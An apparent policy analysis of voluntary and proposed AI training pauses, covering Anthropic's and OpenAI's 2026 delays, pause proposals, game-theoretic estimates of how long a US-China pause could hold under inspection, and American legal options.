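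The delay applies to one stage of work on one model. Anthropic can still run smaller experiments and do post-training on models it has already pretrained. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If they stay there, the move could slow progress more than the six-week delay will.

Anthropic has also adopted a short deployment lag. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into better capabilities, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The rough method that gave a loss of three and a half months for a year under a nine-month lag gives a loss of about nine days for a year under this one. That loss is small, but it would grow as models did more of the research. The rule also gives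 Anthropic some practice in keeping its best model out of its own research.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's pretraining delay is real. One commenter asks whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Another replies that if Anthropic were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, an insider would probably report it. People had similar doubts about OpenAI in August. 刘 mentions online speculation that companies could use safety pauses to explain training runs that had gone badly.

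Calculating a milestone delay would require Anthropic's original schedule. Even an honest company might not know exactly when it would have started a training run, since large runs are often delayed for technical reasons.

### Delays too short to measure

These delays would be hard to detect even with perfect records. The table shows the most progress that each delay could have prevented, assuming that all progress stopped while it lasted. These figures are based on the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and a doubling of time horizons every 110 days.

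| Delay | Days | Points lost on Epoch AI's index | Reduction in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | 11 | 0.4 | 7% |
| OpenAI, both pauses | 25 | 1.0 | 15% |
| Anthropic | 42 | 1.6 | 23% |
| A twelve-month full stop | 365 | 14 | 90% |

The true losses are smaller because a lot of research continued. By comparison, METR changed GPT-5's measured time horizon by 55% just by revising its task suite. Companies also release models at irregular intervals, so a model that is six weeks late is hard to distinguish from one released as planned. A year-long full stop would be obvious in either time horizons or release dates.

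So far, these cases can test only fairly basic claims. They show that a leading company can stop some of its frontier training, restart it within weeks, and keep releasing models in the meantime. They also show that "paused training" can mean several different things at the same company in the same month. They can't yet distinguish a shifted path from a recovering one.

### What 2027 could add

Anthropic's next model should be the most informative case. If the company's chip stock quadruples and its methods improve 3.5-fold each year, a six-week delay leaves it with about 17% more chips and about 16% better methods. It could use both to train a stronger model than it had planned. If the schedule recovers, that model would still arrive late, but the one after it might arrive on time. If the whole schedule has shifted, both would be about six weeks late.

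The effect of Anthropic's delay will be hard to detect. In Gan's model, if all capability research stops for six weeks, a milestone originally due 18 months after the stop began arrives only about two weeks late. Anthropic's narrower delay should have an even smaller effect. Researchers could compare Anthropic with a competitor that kept to its schedule, but the two companies would also differ in chips, staff and luck.

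OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning could provide evidence in a separate dispute over whether companies can skip steps when they scale up. The company used the waiting time for smaller runs. If it then went straight to the planned size and got the expected results, that would suggest that companies need not lose much preparation time in a pause that still allowed smaller runs. If the large run failed in ways that didn't show up in the smaller ones, that would strengthen the case for scaling in steps. To judge this, outsiders would need to know the size of each run, when it started and what OpenAI had expected from it.

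### From six weeks to a year

Better data on these delays would still be weak evidence about a twelve-month legal pause, because companies can fill a few weeks with work they had already planned, such as finishing post-training, analysing old experiments and fixing their security. After several months, they would start to run out of useful work that the rule allowed. A year-long pause might therefore set progress back more than nine times as much as a six-week one.

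Chips and methods could have the opposite effect. A year under a cap on run size would let a company prepare for a much larger jump than six weeks would. Six weeks is also too short to affect chip orders or persuade many researchers to change careers.

The companies also chose when to stop and exactly what to stop. They had good reason to pick a time when a delay would do them little harm, and a law would give them less choice. A company that pauses alone can also learn from the models its competitors continue to release. A law that bound all the companies would remove that source of ideas, as well as some of the pressure to restart.

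That pressure limits how long a voluntary delay is likely to last. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes stopping or pausing AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable". A company whose leader holds that view may accept several short delays but is unlikely to accept a year-long one.

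## Evidence on how long a pause could last

A law that stopped every American AI company would still leave Chinese companies free to carry on, so how long a pause could last depends largely on how far behind they are and whether their government would agree to stop them too.

### Proposals from two months to several decades

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. It proposed using the time to agree on shared safety rules, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop voluntarily. No leading company stopped, and no government required them to.

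In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is a milestone delay, and the pause needed to produce it would probably be longer. In Gan's model of a single company, delaying the last milestone of an 18-month takeoff by one year takes a full stop of about 23 months, and delaying it by two years takes about 39. (These are new calculations from the catch-up formula.)

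Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside each company, then limits that companies in democratic countries agree on with their governments' help, and finally an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. He doesn't propose a full stop of any length, but his November essay adds a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a trial of the idea and could also be lengthened, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

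The proposed 60-day wait would delay ASI by 126 days, well short of a year, according to a simulation by Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, which used the AI Futures Project's model. The delay is longer than 60 days, presumably because the rule applies again to each new model, but it is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. Lifland gives similar figures for a wait of 60 to 90 days, with a delay of about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for top-expert-dominating AI. Even these figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. By the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

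The AI company employees' open letter of July 2026 called for an international effort, and the AI Futures Project responded with four options for American regulation. The most demanding is a ceiling on risk, under which outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe and the government might require it to stay below 1% a month. The first option is a temporary pause, which would last until officials were ready to enforce compute floors or a deployment lag, both of which let training resume. Preparing the next rule could take several times as long as planned, as it did during the gain-of-function pause.

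The AI Futures Project makes a far more ambitious international proposal in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They do this by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The two governments agree to the plan in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040. The five-year pause accounts for about half of the ten-year delay, and slower progress beforehand accounts for the rest.

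*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. The restrictions have no set end date and would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risks. People could keep using current AI. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

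| Proposal | What it restricts | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least 6 months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of each new model in AI research | 60–90 days per model at first |
| AI Futures Project, for the United States | Frontier progress at American companies | Until other rules are ready |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Frontier progress worldwide | 5 years, after about 6 years of slower progress |
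| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and dangerous research worldwide | Until development is safe |

### China's catch-up time

If only American companies paused, their lead over Chinese companies would shrink. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies would soon run out of new American models to distil and methods to use.

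Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this explanation into an equation. The follower closes the capability gap, G, at the speed

a + δG

where a is its own research and δG is what it learns from the leader. The second term shrinks with the gap, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, with u = δG₀ / a

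Here u compares what the follower was learning from the leader with what it was discovering for itself. For a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, u has to be about 3.9, which means that the follower gets about 80% of its progress from the leader. With these values, it closes half of the gap in just under four months and 69% in six, then needs another six months for the remaining 31%. (The dates for the partial gaps are new calculations.)

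Nobody has measured the 80%. Gan infers it from two estimates by the AI Futures Project, which are judgments. In the full version of the model, where research also accelerates, the share is 81%. The follower's own research is then only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. That seems low for China, given the 7% in Epoch AI's comparison of two data centres. In another of Gan's cases, which corresponds to about 7% and has the same six-month lead, the follower catches up in 9.1 months instead of 12. If Chinese companies have more compute than that, they would catch up even sooner.

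American policy could lengthen the catch-up time by making American work harder to copy or steal, or by slowing the follower's own research. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for tighter chip controls, raises it to 13.5 months. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies are so poorly protected against theft by governments that a pause might increase their eventual lead if they used the time to improve security.

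A government could also let research continue slowly. In the basic model, an American leader that gives 0.85% of its compute to capability research stays just ahead until it reaches top-expert-dominating AI, after almost four years instead of 18 months. But by the end its lead has shrunk to almost nothing, so it has no time to respond to a surprise. With 2.5% of its compute, it would always be at least 2.9 months from being caught. The 0.85% figure depends on the follower's research being very weak, and a stronger rival would leave the leader much less room to go this slowly.

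### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

If both countries paused, the capability gap between them would stay the same. But the agreement would become harder to keep because both would continue to accumulate chips. A country that secretly restarted after a year would have four times as much compute as at the beginning, so it could advance faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it restarted after one year, and 5.7 months if it restarted after two.

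Gan asks how long both governments would still prefer the agreement to a race. Each receives a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other waits gets 3.2, and the country that waits gets 0.6. Inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, so the chance that they find it within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country would then restart its own research, leaving both with the payoff for racing. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

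2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the monthly discovery rate. Before that loss, the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so a country will accept a discovery rate of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. For monitoring to be adequate, the discovery rate multiplied by the window in months must be at least 0.383, so the window must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on adequate monitoring would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

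The agreement would hold longer, until month 25.5, if both countries also committed to the same safety research, because it would then be worth more to each of them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until at least month 31.8. The example assumes a 36-month pause, so by then the follower wouldn't have enough time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

The same reasoning is encouraging for a twelve-month pause. At the beginning, a follower that cheats needs the whole twelve months to catch up. After six months it needs more than ten, but the leader will restart in six. A follower could therefore never overtake before the pause ended, even if nobody caught it. If catching up takes only 9.1 months at the beginning, cheating could succeed, but only if it began within roughly the first four months. (These are new calculations from Gan's catch-up times.)

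A five-year pause like Plan A's is much harder to sustain. Extrapolating the catch-up times suggests that the agreement would fail after about three years even if monitoring cost half as much. To last five years, it would need still cheaper monitoring, larger gains from cooperation, or a limit on the growth of compute.

### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

| Version of Gan's example | Last month at which both countries would keep to the agreement |
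|---|---|
| Basic version | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Follower's own research matches about 7% of the leader's compute | 8.0 |
| Leader could also win by cheating, with 12 months' worth of full-speed progress | 12.4 |
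| Follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

Gan acknowledges that the payoffs have no evidence behind them, and the cost of monitoring has none either. Gan also assumes that inspectors' findings are public and always correct, that inspections don't reveal anything that would weaken a country's security, that a pause doesn't affect the growth of compute, and that the two governments can't renegotiate. Repeated renewals might make cooperation easier, while false alarms might make it harder. Even if both governments would prefer to pause, they could still race because each expects the other to.

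The example also treats being overtaken, even briefly, as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower races still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first, less than four months after restarting. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from and depends on its own weak research. If only the final milestone mattered, the leader could therefore wait much longer. But governments would probably worry about what a rival could do with a temporary lead, such as launch cyberattacks.

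In this model, the agreement holds because a country caught cheating loses enough to make the gamble unattractive, even though a secret programme would often succeed. It would succeed 68% of the time at the minimum level of monitoring, and about half the time at the beginning of the pause even if the countries spent as much on monitoring as the agreement was worth to them. A government that wanted to be almost sure of catching a cheat would need much cheaper monitoring.

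How long a pause could last also depends on how dangerous countries think a race would be. When Gan replaces the example's risks with those of the takeoff simulation, in which racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time, a country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is not credible. After six months of safety research, racing is safe enough for the threat to be credible, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

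These dates are much more useful for showing that the time to respond shrinks, and what shortens or lengthens it, than for estimating the exact number of months. The main practical lesson is that inspectors would have to work faster in the second year than in the first.

### American law and politics

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down, even with little time to set up the rules. A pause would be the easiest rule to enforce, since auditors would only have to check that all of a company's compute was serving outside customers. But Congress may need to approve some of the group's other options, and any agency with the power to compel audits.

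The government acted quickly when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but it relied on export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. A ban on training inside the United States would probably need a different legal basis. The AI Futures Project mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, as a possible way to control the supply of compute. No president has used the act to stop AI training, and a company that lost billions of dollars to such an order would have good reason to challenge it in court. A pause based on a new law would be harder to overturn, but it would take longer to start.

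Companies could also agree on a slowdown among themselves. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination face legal obstacles and would need the government's support. His proposed legislation would let the government block a company's frontier training, after a defined administrative process, if the training posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This could pause training at one company, for no fixed length of time, while others continued.

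The bills Amodei supports in Congress are mainly about China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, and describes them as part of Amodei's answer to the worry that China would overtake a cautious United States. None would stop American training. They could help a pause last longer by slowing Chinese companies, but judging by Gan's figures, the gain would probably be a month or two unless the controls cut research speed by much more than 25%.

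President Trump's administration currently prefers self-regulation. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves room for later laws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The same day, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI. A mandatory twelve-month pause would require a major change of policy, which a serious accident might prompt.

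China's likely response is harder to judge. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could help the two governments deal with an accident, but inspecting each other's data centres requires much more trust. In Plan A, each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, and companies train only in audited data centres. The AI Futures Project warns that without years of preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips to convince the other that it had stopped training.

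If the United States paused, Chinese leaders might follow because they also fear losing control of AI, or they might see a chance to take the lead. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Under this plan, the talks would have to succeed before China caught up, so the two governments would have about a year to agree on a system of inspection that neither has ever used.

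### Is a year too long or too short?

Amodei opposes a pause because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, companies can build it safely, and delay would lead to deaths. Semafor reports that some supporters of faster AI development reject Plan A because they don't accept that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Someone who holds either view would see little reason to renew a pause and might end one as soon as it had served its immediate purpose.

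Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but doubts Amodei's view that good engineering and a moderate slowdown can make the risks very small. Lifland also objects, because he doesn't expect researchers to learn how to make superintelligence safe within a year or two, even with AI helping them. He thinks they will need many years.

Others want a complete stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing to 85 km/h. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to less than three months.

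Supporters of a long pause disagree about whether governments could maintain one. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a complete and permanent halt, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, perhaps at a worse time for international relations. It adds that the longer the halt lasted, the more likely someone would be to build superintelligence in secret. Plan A therefore aims for a temporary pause with a planned restart, though the AI Futures Project concedes that Plan S might be the better plan.

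One commenter on the Plan A announcement, who helped to produce the scenario, would rather restrict the supply of compute and let methods keep improving. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would also remove what makes the catch-up time shrink in Gan's model. Another commenter would restrict the sharing of research as well, because if someone published a method that needed very little compute, governments could no longer prevent superintelligence by monitoring large data centres. A third replies that if the American and Chinese governments both knew of such a method, each could use it secretly, and the agreement would be very hard to sustain.

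These opinions are about what governments could achieve and don't include the odds that a government will try. The failure of the 2023 letter and the current American position suggest that a mandatory pause in the next year is unlikely. The lengths below apply if one begins anyway.

### Plausible lengths

A pause that bound only American companies would probably last between four and twelve months. China might close half of the capability gap in four months and all of it in nine to twelve, and political pressure to restart would be growing by the fourth month. Better security and tighter chip controls might extend the limit to about 15 months. Official pauses in other fields have often lasted longer than planned, but the halt in nuclear testing, where rivals had the most to gain from restarting, ended when one of them resumed testing. A twelve-month American pause is therefore near the upper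 end of what a government could maintain, and it would probably end early if a Chinese model came close to the American frontier.

An agreement between the United States and China could plausibly last one to three years if a working inspection system were in place when it began. Twelve months would be among the easier lengths to maintain, because a side that cheated would have little time to gain an advantage before everyone restarted. The three-year estimate depends on monitoring being cheap and on China relying heavily on American research. If Chinese companies became nearly as strong as American ones, even a one-year agreement would need much better monitoring. A pause of five years or more would probably also require limits on chip production to keep the time available to respond to a secret programme from shrinking further.
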